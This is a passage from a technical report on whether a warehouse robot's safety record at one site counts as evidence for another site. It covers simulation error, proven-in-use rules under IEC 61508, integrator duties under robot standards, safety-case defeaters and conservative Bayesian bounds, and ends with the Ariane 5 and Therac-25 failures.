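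and the same holds for two policies. The errors cancel only if they are about equal. For policies in one scene they often are, because the same simulated floor and objects mislead all of them in similar ways. Two sites have different floors and objects.

Hickok's data contain a small example of errors that don't cancel. GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in nine of nine simulated runs but three of nine real ones. When the task was to move an object until it reached another, it succeeded in four of nine runs both in simulation and on the real arm. The bin task therefore looked much easier than the other task in simulation but not on the real arm. Hickok mostly blames the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place.

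### Does simulation preserve differences between sites?

No study has compared two real sites with simulated copies of both. The closest evidence comes from studies that change one scene and check whether simulation shows the same drop in success.

Good simulators can rank kinds of change by how much they hurt a policy's performance. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, generated video did this for one policy with few mistakes, although the success rates it predicted were too low throughout. *REALM* (2025), a simulator that its developers checked against nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, also tracked real performance under changed conditions.

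Other simulators can misjudge which changes hurt performance most. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three of them with 1,115 real runs. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout, reworded instructions, and changes in lighting and appearance. REALM reproduced that order. VLA-Arena made layout by far the most damaging, and SIMPLER did not test unfamiliar objects. If one site differed from A in its layout and another in its objects, an owner relying on VLA-Arena would have wrongly chosen the one with different objects as the closer match.

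Relative effects seem to carry over better than raw success rates. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on five tasks under seven conditions, in simulation and on a real arm. Simulated success rates accounted for only about half the variation in the real ones. After they divided each rate by the rate under unchanged conditions, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average.

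This suggests a forecast for B: multiply A's real success rate by the ratio of simulated success at B to simulated success at A. If simulated success is 95% at A and 85% at B, and real success at A is 90%, the forecast is about 81%. But someone could equally use the ratio of failures. Simulated failures triple, from 5% to 15%, so real failures would rise from 10% to 30%, and the forecast becomes 70%. The experiment doesn't show which method is right, and their forecasts can differ greatly when failure rates are low.

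Video generators trained to predict what a robot's cameras will see next do worse when small changes have large effects. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate fell by at least 30 points from one scene to the other. The models understated the fall in 95% of cases and often got the direction of the change wrong. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement. The reference success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the test doesn't show whether the models also miss sharp drops on real robots. This kind of error is dangerous for an owner comparing warehouses because it makes two sites look more alike than they are.

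Real runs at B can correct a simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. In the simplest version, the owner runs the same scenes in reality and in simulation, subtracts the average simulated outcome from the average real one, and adds the difference to the average from the large simulation. This removes the bias, but the correction is noisy unless simulation and reality usually agree on individual scenes. In Hickok's results, they agreed on 56% to 91% of layouts, depending on the system. For three of the five systems, the corrected estimate would be noisier than an estimate from the 45 real runs alone, however many simulated runs the owner added.

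Simulation still can't reliably show how often hazardous failures will happen. The 100,000 simulated crossings might include 40 collisions with simulated pickers at A and 120 at B, but A's real record has no collisions to check the 40 against. The simulated collisions can help the owner plan real trials, though. If most of the extra ones at B happen at one blind corner, the owner can put the dummy there and spend the first day of real runs on that corner.

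## What do safety standards accept as evidence from another site?

The owner's evidence from trials at warehouse B has to satisfy an assessor, who works from published standards. These standards follow two traditions. In older safety engineering, for equipment such as railway signals and chemical plants, a record of earlier service can count towards approval under strict conditions. In robot safety, whoever installs a robot must assess each installation afresh, even if the robot has a clean record elsewhere. Both traditions cover hazardous failures but not failed tasks.

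### Counting hours in service

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronics and software that keep machines from hurting people. It sorts their *safety functions*, such as cutting a robot's motors when a scanner detects someone too close, into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). A SIL 1 function that acts more than once a year must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level cuts the allowed failure rate to a tenth of the previous one.

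A manufacturer normally reaches a level by following the standard throughout development. For software that already exists, a proven-in-use argument offers another route. In guidance on such software, IEC (2000) allows an owner to add together the operating hours from several sites, but only on four conditions:

- The software version is identical to the one the owner wants to use.
- The operational profile is similar.
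- There is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures.
- The statistical prerequisites hold. For example, no failure has occurred, and there was an adequate way of detecting one.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
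| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The hours come from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. IEC uses the lowest rate in each band, which gives the longest time. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from Analog Devices, a chipmaker that supplies safety electronics, suggests this is because a component is usually only one part of a safety function, so it may use only a tenth of the failures permitted for that function. The 2010 edition of the standard keeps the 30 million hours for SIL 2. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the time for the same failure rate to 12 million hours.

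A warehouse robot's record falls far short of these figures. If each of A's 3,000 crossings took a minute, they would total 50 hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, would need five years without a dangerous failure to reach SIL 1 this way, and 50 years to reach SIL 2.

IEC also gives figures in *demands*, the occasions on which a safety function has to act. For SIL 2, the figure is 3,000 demands without a failure. A's record has 3,000 crossings, but crossing an empty aisle makes no demand on the function that stops the robot for people. If a picker steps out on one crossing in 400, the record contains seven or eight demands. The figures are also meant for functions that act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. At 100 crossings a day, a picker would step out about every four days, so the requirement in hours applies instead.

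The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends much less operating time. Its 2003 edition, as quoted by Schäbe and Braband (2015) in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, recommends 1 million operating hours for SIL 3 and SIL 4, at least two years' experience with different equipment, a safety analysis, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband point out that the standard doesn't explain these numbers.

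By IEC's formula, 1 million failure-free hours support a claim of at most about 3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. The safety analysis and documentation would therefore have to justify the difference between SIL 1 and SIL 3 or 4. Citing a clean record "to EN 50129" is a very different statistical claim from citing it "to IEC 61508".

Sources differ on how much evidence the same safety integrity level (SIL) requires. Schäbe and Braband require 300,000 hours for SIL 1, a tenth of IEC's figure. Their figure corresponds to the highest failure rate in the SIL 1 band (3 ÷ 0.00001 per hour = 300,000 hours), while IEC's corresponds to the lowest. An assessor should therefore ask which failure rate a record is meant to support, as well as which level.

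### Why the conditions are necessary

Schäbe and Braband, who worked for the testing company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, derived the conditions for a proven-in-use argument from a model of how software fails. They treat a program as deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same output. A fault can therefore go unnoticed until the environment supplies a sequence of inputs that triggers it. All the randomness in the model comes from the environment.

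Let a_i be the average time between occasions when the environment triggers fault i. If there are many faults, each triggered rarely and independently of the others, a theorem by the mathematician Grigelionis shows that the failures together approach a *Poisson process*. In such a process, failures occur independently at a constant rate, here

$$\lambda=\sum_i\frac{1}{a_i}$$

The formula e^(−λt) follows from this, as does the fact that a failure rate depends on both the program and its environment. Suppose a fault makes a robot misjudge distance when low sun falls on a forklift's reflective tape. That might happen once in 100,000 hours in a warehouse with few windows and once in 1,000 hours in one with a glass roof. The fault would then add 100 times as much to λ in the second building, although the software is the same.

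For two sites with failure rates λ_A and λ_B, and t_A and t_B hours of operation, the chance that neither site has a failure is

$$e^{-(\lambda_A t_A+\lambda_B t_B)}$$

Hours from sites A and B can be added directly only if the two sites' rates are equal. If B's rate is k times A's, each hour at A counts as 1/k hours at B, so 10,000 hours at A count as 5,000 at B when B is twice as dangerous. Requiring similar environments keeps k close to 1.

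The rate must also stay constant over time. Schäbe and Braband conclude that even a bug fix usually makes a component count as a different one. Two accidents illustrate the requirements. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4 on a different flight path, and the makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine had changed the system itself.

The records have to be complete because the calculation uses both the number of failures and t. Schäbe and Braband require a record of every failure, all time in use, and any time a unit was out of service. If a company ships 20 robots but keeps eight in a storeroom as spares, counting hours for all 20 overstates t by two-thirds. Analog Devices lists other ways records can mislead, such as when staff don't report failures with minor consequences or when a backup system hides a failure by compensating for it.

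Analog Devices also objects that software failures depend on inputs and not really on time. Schäbe and Braband's model can still use hours in a steady environment, because inputs arrive at a steady rate and hours therefore track the number of inputs. Hours are no longer a good measure when that rate varies. A robot that patrols empty aisles all night collects hours quickly but meets few people, so 1,000 night hours provide little evidence about the day shift.

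The assumption of many rare, independent faults is harder to defend for a learned policy. A policy that handles wet floors badly has a broad weakness that can cause clusters of failures whenever it rains. Schäbe and Braband's argument therefore suits a conventional stop function much better than the learned policy that drives the robot.

### How similar is "similar"?

IEC's guidance requires a "similar" operational profile before hours from several sites can be combined. But the owner must also meet statistical prerequisites, one of which is that the inputs in the record have the same distribution as the inputs in operation. If an assessor applies that literally, no two warehouses qualify. The guidance doesn't explain how much the profiles may differ or how to measure the difference.

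In one of its worked examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several installations over several years, but only an estimated one run in 100 meets the prerequisites, so 75,000 runs count. The example describes this estimate as conservative but doesn't show where the factor of 100 comes from. The same discount would leave 30 of warehouse A's 3,000 runs and raise the bound on the hazardous failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

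Readers of the 2010 edition also describe its rule on changed environments differently. According to Cristal Standards (2026), the operating environment has to match the intended application. On that reading, B's wetter floors could be enough to rule out the evidence. Analog Devices describes the same clause as requiring an impact analysis of any differences between the old and new environments, which would include the wetter floors. The company adds that the clause doesn't specify which differences matter, and suggests a few from a hardware engineer's point of view, such as temperature range and power supply.

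The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from an industry group that promotes good use of the standard, requires evidence that the application is "clearly comparable" but doesn't define "comparable". The minimum evidence also includes records of firmware revisions and a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Its guidance leaves overall responsibility with the end user, even if a supplier does the assessment, so the owner of B remains responsible for the judgment even if the robot's manufacturer makes it.

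An owner could fill this gap with the scale factor S from the earlier worst-case calculation, which counted site A's 3,000 runs as 600 at site B. That would at least make the discount explicit, but IEC's guidance sets no limit on S, so the assessor would have to judge whether two sites with S = 5 still count as similar.

The third edition of this part of the standard may be clearer. IEC (2026) says it revises the guidance on proven in use with new wording, explanations and examples. The catalogue entry lists the edition as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. A draft, IEC (2025), has a separate clause on when operating history is an effective guide to future use, and another section on the difficulties of modelling software statistically. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition as expected in early 2027, so assessors still apply the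 2010 edition.

### Policies that keep changing

The requirement for an identical software version causes the most trouble for learned policies, because a developer may retrain a policy every few weeks and an installer may adapt it to each building. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats software changed after a dangerous failure as a new item, because changing a design is not a repair in the usual sense of reliability engineering. Its operating record then restarts from zero.

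Suppose a company retrains its policy every 30 days. At 100 crossings a day, warehouse A collects 3,000 runs with each version, so its bound never gets below 1 in 1,000 however many years the robot works there. If 20 similar warehouses run the same version, they collect 60,000 runs in 30 days, and a clean record lowers the bound to 1 in 20,000. Frequent retraining leaves too little time to collect evidence at one site, which makes sharing it between sites more valuable.

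Adapting the policy to each warehouse removes this advantage. The company would then have 20 versions with 3,000 runs each, and no two sites would meet IEC's first condition. An owner choosing between one policy for all sites and a separate policy adapted to each should weigh this loss of evidence against the better fit.

ISO/IEC (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes a similar problem. If AI continuously improves a model, the model's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested, which undermines the earlier verification. The report adds that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III can't be shown to have the required safety properties even with such methods. Deep learning models are more likely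 to be Class II or III.

The report also sorts AI by its role, which offers a way around the problem. A learned policy can drive the robot while a conventional scanner with fixed software stops it when a person is too close. The policy is then outside the safety function, though it may still affect how often that function has to act. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the scanner's operating record, provided the scanner and its software are unchanged.

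The robot's overall record doesn't stay valid in the same way. Suppose the scanner and brakes fail 1 in 10,000 times they have to stop the robot, and the robot needs such a stop on 2% of crossings. A hazardous failure then happens on 1 in 500,000 crossings. If a retrained policy drives closer to people and needs a stop on 4% of crossings, the rate doubles to 1 in 250,000, even though the safety function hasn't changed. An owner who relies on this design has to monitor how often the robot stops after each update. The record of stops also has to come from floors like B's, because the wheels can slide even when the scanner works perfectly.

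ISO and IEC are working on firmer rules. According to DIN, the German standards body, the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it with existing functional safety standards. Its published scope doesn't mention operating records from other sites. The comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508-1 will also clarify how its scope treats AI.

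### Assessing each installation

Robot standards instead split the work between two parties. The *manufacturer* designs the robot and tests each model once. The *integrator*, which may be a specialist company or the owner, installs the robot and fits it into a particular site, and starts this work again at each new site.

The current standard for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition dates from June 2023. Its scope states that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects the truck's safety, and refers to an annex on preparing the zone to remove the associated hazards (ISO, 2023). A truck that passed all its factory tests can therefore still be unsafe in a badly prepared aisle.

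ISO 10218 makes the same division for industrial robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it. An arm that lifts cartons with a soft gripper at A may hold a cutting tool at B. The manufacturer's evidence about the arm still applies, but the application has new hazards, so the integrator needs a new risk assessment. The US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, also has one part for the robot and another, ANSI/A3 R15.08-2, for integrating it into a site.

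The table shows how the division might work for the robot moving from A to B.

| Question | Manufacturer, once for each model | Integrator, at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot stop in time? | Measures stopping distances for stated speeds, loads and floor friction | Measures the floor's friction and sets the speed limits |
| Does it detect people? | Specifies the scanner's range and tests it | Looks for blind corners, glass and stacked goods that block the view |
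| Can people get out of its way? | States how much clearance the robot needs | Measures the aisles and plans the routes |
| Do people know how to behave near it? | Writes the instructions | Finds out who uses the aisles and trains them |

Braking shows how the manufacturer's tests and the integrator's checks work together. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, as specified by the manufacturer, with speed and friction among the factors. A manufacturer's tests might establish that a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s stops within 0.2 metres if the floor's friction is at least 0.60. The integrator then checks whether the site's floor meets that condition. In the earlier example, A's friction is 0.70, so the test result applies there. Soapy B has a friction of 0.15, so the result doesn't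 apply until someone cleans the floor or lowers the speed.

In this approach, the integrator compares each site with the manufacturer's limits rather than comparing A with B, and the same factory tests apply to every site that meets those limits. This still relies on a form of conditional exchangeability, because it assumes that floors with equal friction affect the robot equally at any site. That assumption is much easier to defend than a claim that two whole warehouses are alike, because it concerns only one measured quantity.

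Checking a site against set limits works less well for conditions that have no agreed limit. An integrator can measure friction with an instrument, but no instrument measures how temporary workers will behave around a robot or whether a learned policy will recognize an unusual load. Passing every check shows that site B meets the known conditions for safe use, but it doesn't give a failure rate. An owner who wants to claim fewer than 1 hazardous failure in 1,000 runs there needs other evidence.

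The record from A is still useful to the integrator at B, mainly where something went wrong. For example, if A's log contains two near misses beside a cold-store door, where pickers come out quickly and the scanner's view is poor, the integrator should look for similar doors at B. If A had no near misses at its doors, the integrator should still check B's, because the clean record may depend on how A's staff use the doors. Evidence from another site can therefore add a hazard to the assessment much more easily than it can remove one.

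### Changing the robot for a new site

Moving a robot often involves changing it, which can change who is responsible for it. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in service, that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk in a way that requires certain additional protective measures.

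An owner who moves an unaltered robot to B hasn't modified it in this sense. Retraining its policy for B's narrow aisles may count as a modification, depending on whether the manufacturer planned for such retraining and how it affects the risk. The definition covers changes to the machine, so it doesn't help decide whether two buildings are similar. A robot can have the same legal status at A and B and still be much more dangerous at B.

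UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, fits neither tradition neatly. It requires the developer to write a safety case for a stated operational design domain, but doesn't set a required number of miles or hours. A developer can cite a good record in one city to support operating in another if the safety case justifies its relevance. This gives the developer more freedom than IEC's four conditions, but the assessor must judge whether the justification is good enough because the standard has no fixed test of similarity between places.

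### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are a hard case for the division between machine and site, because their makers promote them as able to work almost anywhere. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, concluded that the current standards framework was not designed for them. Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without balancing, but a humanoid has to balance continuously.

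This affects even basic evidence, such as a stopping test. Cutting the motors leaves a wheeled robot standing in place, but a humanoid may fall. The danger of a fall depends on whether the humanoid is on a ramp, how heavy its load is and who is beside it. A clean record of emergency stops on site A's level floor is therefore weak evidence that they will be safe on site B's loading dock.

ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, identified gaps in the existing ones. ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The new standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025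 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

A robot can move to a site that a standard doesn't cover. ISO limits the draft to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access, and excludes hazards related to severe conditions such as work in freezers. The draft therefore wouldn't cover a humanoid that moves from an ordinary warehouse to a shop, or the freezer hazards it would meet in a frozen-food store. The robot's record from the first warehouse might still be informative, but the owner couldn't use the standard to argue that the new site is safe.

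ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integrating these robots into applications. For industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance, ISO had a working draft of Part 1 (ISO 26058-1) by June 2026 and also left integration to a later part. In both projects, ISO is drafting the manufacturer's duties before those of the integrator, who has to decide how much a robot's record in one building counts as evidence in another.

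## How do engineers argue that two sites are exchangeable, and how do such arguments fail?

An owner who wants to use a robot's record at warehouse A as evidence for warehouse B has to explain why it applies there. Engineers put this explanation in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An assessor then looks for steps in the argument that don't hold.

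### The parts of the argument

The top claim in the owner's safety case might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings at B end in a hazardous failure. Four things support it:

1. The robot made 3,000 crossings at A without a hazardous failure. It had the same hardware and policy version, and staff were looking for such failures.
2. The owner has listed the differences between A and B that could affect hazardous failures.
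3. For each difference, the owner gives a reason why it doesn't make B more dangerous.
4. Measurements and trials at B support those reasons.

To use site A's record as evidence for site B, the owner only has to defend the claim that B is no worse than A, which is weaker than full exchangeability. If B is safer than A, the sites are not exchangeable, because knowing which site a record came from helps predict risk, but A's record is still a cautious guide to B.

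*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write safety cases, in which each step should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The step from "we have answered every difference on the list" to "B is no worse than A" is not deductive, because the list may be incomplete. To make it deductive, the owner has to add a *side claim* that no other difference matters, which is the hardest claim to support. If the owner has no evidence for it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving it in the case as an unsupported claim, so that everyone can see the gap.

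They also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

$$\frac{P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid \text{not } c)}{P(e\mid c)+P(e\mid \text{not } c)}$$

Suppose engineers claim that B's floor grips as well as A's. A's clean record is equally likely whether or not B's floor is soapy, so it has zero weight as evidence for this claim. Now suppose a good friction reading at B has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Its weight is the difference, 0.8.

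### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because nobody at site A logged near misses on the night shift. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a trial at site B in which the robot slid past its stopping line.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, *indefeasibility*, requires that the owner has searched thoroughly for defeaters, that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and that someone has examined any smaller doubts and consciously accepted them. Since people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, they also suggest asking a second team to write a *countercase*, here an argument that B is more dangerous than A. The second team's job is easier because one strong defeater is enough.

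The table shows how this might work for three differences between A and B.

| Difference | Owner's answer | Doubts about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| B has a loading ramp and A has none | Keep the robot off the ramp | Someone may change the route, or push the robot onto the ramp and restart it |
| More of B's crossings are wet or crowded | Add 240 clean wet runs and 360 clean crowded runs at A | Staged puddles may not resemble B's, and the wet runs may come from only a few days |
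| B hires temporary workers who have never seen a robot | None yet | New workers may step into the robot's path, or freeze in it |

The owner can address the first difference with steel posts set closer together than the robot's width, which keep the robot off the ramp however it gets there. A line on the robot's map isn't enough, because software or staff can change it.

The second takes 600 extra runs, which give the owner 3,000 clean runs in B's proportions, as calculated earlier. The owner can address the doubts by comparing the friction of a staged puddle with that of a real one at B, and by spreading the wet runs over several weeks.

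The third difference remains unresolved because A's record contains no evidence about newcomers, and staged trials with a dummy can't supply it. Argument can't make up for the missing evidence, but the owner can narrow the claim so that the robot runs only on shifts without temporary workers. The defeater stays in the safety case, and anyone who later wants to extend the robot's hours has to address it.

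An assessor's small doubts about the differences between two sites add up. Suppose the remaining doubt is 1% about the ramp, 2% about the wet and crowded runs, and 2% about differences that nobody listed. These total 5%, so the assessor is at least 95% confident that B is no worse than the adjusted record from A. If temporary workers were present and added 15% more doubt, the assessor could be sure of only at least 80% confidence. A long list of differences also lowers confidence, even if every answer is good. Ten independent answers, each 95% certain, have only a 60% chance of all being correct.

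Such numbers are rough, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer labels such as "low" and "high". They cite a review of twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, which found that every one could produce implausible results.

### How far a clean record reaches into the future

Being 95% confident that B is no worse than A is not enough to make a claim about B's failure rate. Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the clean runs, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete *prior*, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the evidence arrives. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail for a warehouse. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, used in the earlier winter and summer example, instead finds the least favourable prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

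The simplest version concerns one site. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) ask how likely a system is to complete a given amount of future operation without a mishap. The assessor states only a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault, and assumes nothing about its failure rate q if it has one.

After T clean runs, the chance of at least one mishap in the next kT runs is

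$$\frac{(1-P)\,u\,(1-u^k)}{P+(1-P)\,u},\qquad u=(1-q)^T$$

where u is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. If q is high, the fault would probably have shown up already. If q is very low, it probably won't show up soon. The worst case lies in between. For P = 90% and k = 5, the chance of a mishap is greatest when u is about 0.7, and it is then 6%. For A's 3,000 runs, this corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 8,000.

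So if the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the robot's stop function had no dangerous fault, the clean record supports 94% confidence that the next 15,000 runs at A will also be clean, which is 150 days at 100 crossings a day. The number of future runs covered depends heavily on that starting belief. At 95% confidence, the record covers five times its own number of runs if the starting belief was 92%, the same number if it was 82%, and only a fifth as many, or 600 runs, if it was 50%.

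A growing fleet uses up this horizon faster. If a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, its total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is only

$$\sqrt{k+1}-1$$

times the time already elapsed. For k = 5, that is 1.45, so one clean year supports about a year and a half more. The same formula would apply to a company that adds warehouses at a steady rate, but only if runs at each new warehouse are like those at the old ones.

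Bishop and colleagues state that the system and the way people use it must not change. They expect factories and mines to meet this condition more easily than public roads. They consider it plausible that a simple safety monitor, such as a function that brakes when a laser scanner detects an obstacle, has no faults, but they do not generally consider this plausible for complex software that relies on machine learning. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that there is a fault.

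Even if engineers are right that the stop function is fault-free in A's conditions, it may not be in B's, as in the earlier example of low sun on reflective tape.

### A modest belief about two sites

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think some standards may be too strict in rejecting a record after any small change in the system or its use. Such a change can greatly reduce reliability, but they think this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, only less so.

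Their assessor states two beliefs. The first is a confidence θ that each site's failure rate is at most some low target ε. The second is a confidence φ that B's rate is no higher than A's. If φ is at least θ, and neither site has had a failure, the lowest confidence that B's rate is at most p is

$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,G}{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,G+(1-\varphi)\,H+(\varphi-\theta)\,K}$$

Here G is the chance of both clean records if both sites have a failure rate of ε. H is the chance if A never fails and B's rate is just above p. K is the chance if both rates are just above p. With n_A and n_B runs,

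$$G=(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B},\quad H=(1-p)^{n_B},\quad K=(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}$$

The table applies this to the warehouses, with 3,000 clean runs in A's adjusted record. The assessor is 80% confident that each site's hazardous failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to show that B's is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B after 300 clean local runs | Clean local runs needed for 95% |
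|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0 |
| 95% | 93% | 750 |
| 90% | 87% | 1,500 |
| 80% | 74% | 2,380 |
| A's record left out | 84% | 1,730 |

With temporary workers kept off the robot's shifts, the assessor's confidence was 95%, and at that level A's record more than halves the number of local runs needed. With temporary workers present, their confidence was 80%, and using A's record is worse than ignoring it. This is because the least favourable prior includes a case where the robot does badly at A and well at B. A's clean runs rule out that case, which removes some of the assessor's reasons for thinking well of B. Below 80%, the result no longer depends on φ.

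Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is moving to another. The goal is 95% confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is no higher than the average for human drivers, about 1 per 100 million miles. With no evidence from the first city, and 90% confidence that the car's rate is a hundred times lower than that average, the car must drive 75.5 million miles in the second city without a fatality. If the company is 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first, and the car has driven 460 million miles in the first without a fatality, their formula reduces the requirement to about 17 million miles.

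Beyond a certain number, more clean runs at A lower the confidence in B. In the warehouse example, with φ at 95%, A's record helps most at about 3,300 runs. With 30,000 clean runs at A and 300 at B, the confidence in B falls to 49%. The least favourable prior contains a 5% chance that A is perfect and B is just bad enough to miss the target. The longer A runs without a failure, the more likely it is to be perfect, which under this prior makes a bad B more likely too.

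Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject such a belief because experience seldom supports it, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. They treat an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor may have left something out. A warehouse engineer might add, for example, that a robot that is excellent at A is unlikely to be poor at B, but would have to give reasons. Salako and colleagues also warn against trying several forms of the belief and reporting whichever gives the best result.

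### What could justify "no worse"?

The calculation is only as reliable as φ. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for φ, and the most useful for a change of site is evidence that the source site has harsher conditions than the new one. Suppose 20% of A's crossings are wet and 10% of B's are, the failure rate in each condition is the same at both sites, and wet floors are more dangerous than dry ones. Then B's overall failure rate must be lower than A's. The owner needs to know only which condition is worse, not the actual rates. The reweighted bound from earlier couldn't use this knowledge, because it allowed for the possibility that dry floors were more dangerous.

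An owner who plans to use a robot in several warehouses therefore has a reason to start in the hardest one, with extra supervision. Warehouse B has more wet floors and crowds than A, so it would have been the better source of evidence. The reasoning fails if the engineers are wrong about which conditions are hard, or if the new site is easier in one respect and harder in another.

Engineers might also cite an added safeguard at B as justification. If B has an independent monitor that can stop the robot and never causes a new hazard, the robot's failures at B are a subset of those it would have had there without the monitor. This only compares B with and without the monitor, so the owner still needs to compare B with A.

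A third source is history, and Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have made things worse. If a company has moved its robot 20 times and no new site turned out worse than the old one, the true share of bad moves could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so this record alone doesn't justify a φ of 95%. Hazardous failures are also so rare that the company would struggle to tell whether a move had made things worse.

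### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance units ran almost the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the software's conversion of a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit. The software treated this as a fault and shut the unit down, as its specification required.

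The rocket's backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed primary unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist.

Everyone on the project knew that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 flew different trajectories, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. Engineers found seven variables at risk of growing too large. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep them small. For horizontal velocity, one of the three, this was true only on Ariane 4. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the argument depended on a side claim that nobody had written down.

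More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because the number couldn't get that high on Ariane 4's trajectory. One ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed it, and the Board's investigators later reproduced the failure this way. The project had planned to include the real guidance units in its system tests but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

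The part of the software that failed did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, and the Board presumes the project kept it because the engineers didn't want to change software that worked. Standards that count operating history only for an identical version also encourage engineers to leave software unchanged, which preserves its record along with its assumptions about the old environment.

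The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives. For a warehouse robot, these might include the fastest walking speed and the steepest slope that its stop function allows for. Someone could check them against site B in an afternoon.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those machines had independent hardware that could block a dangerous beam. AECL left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

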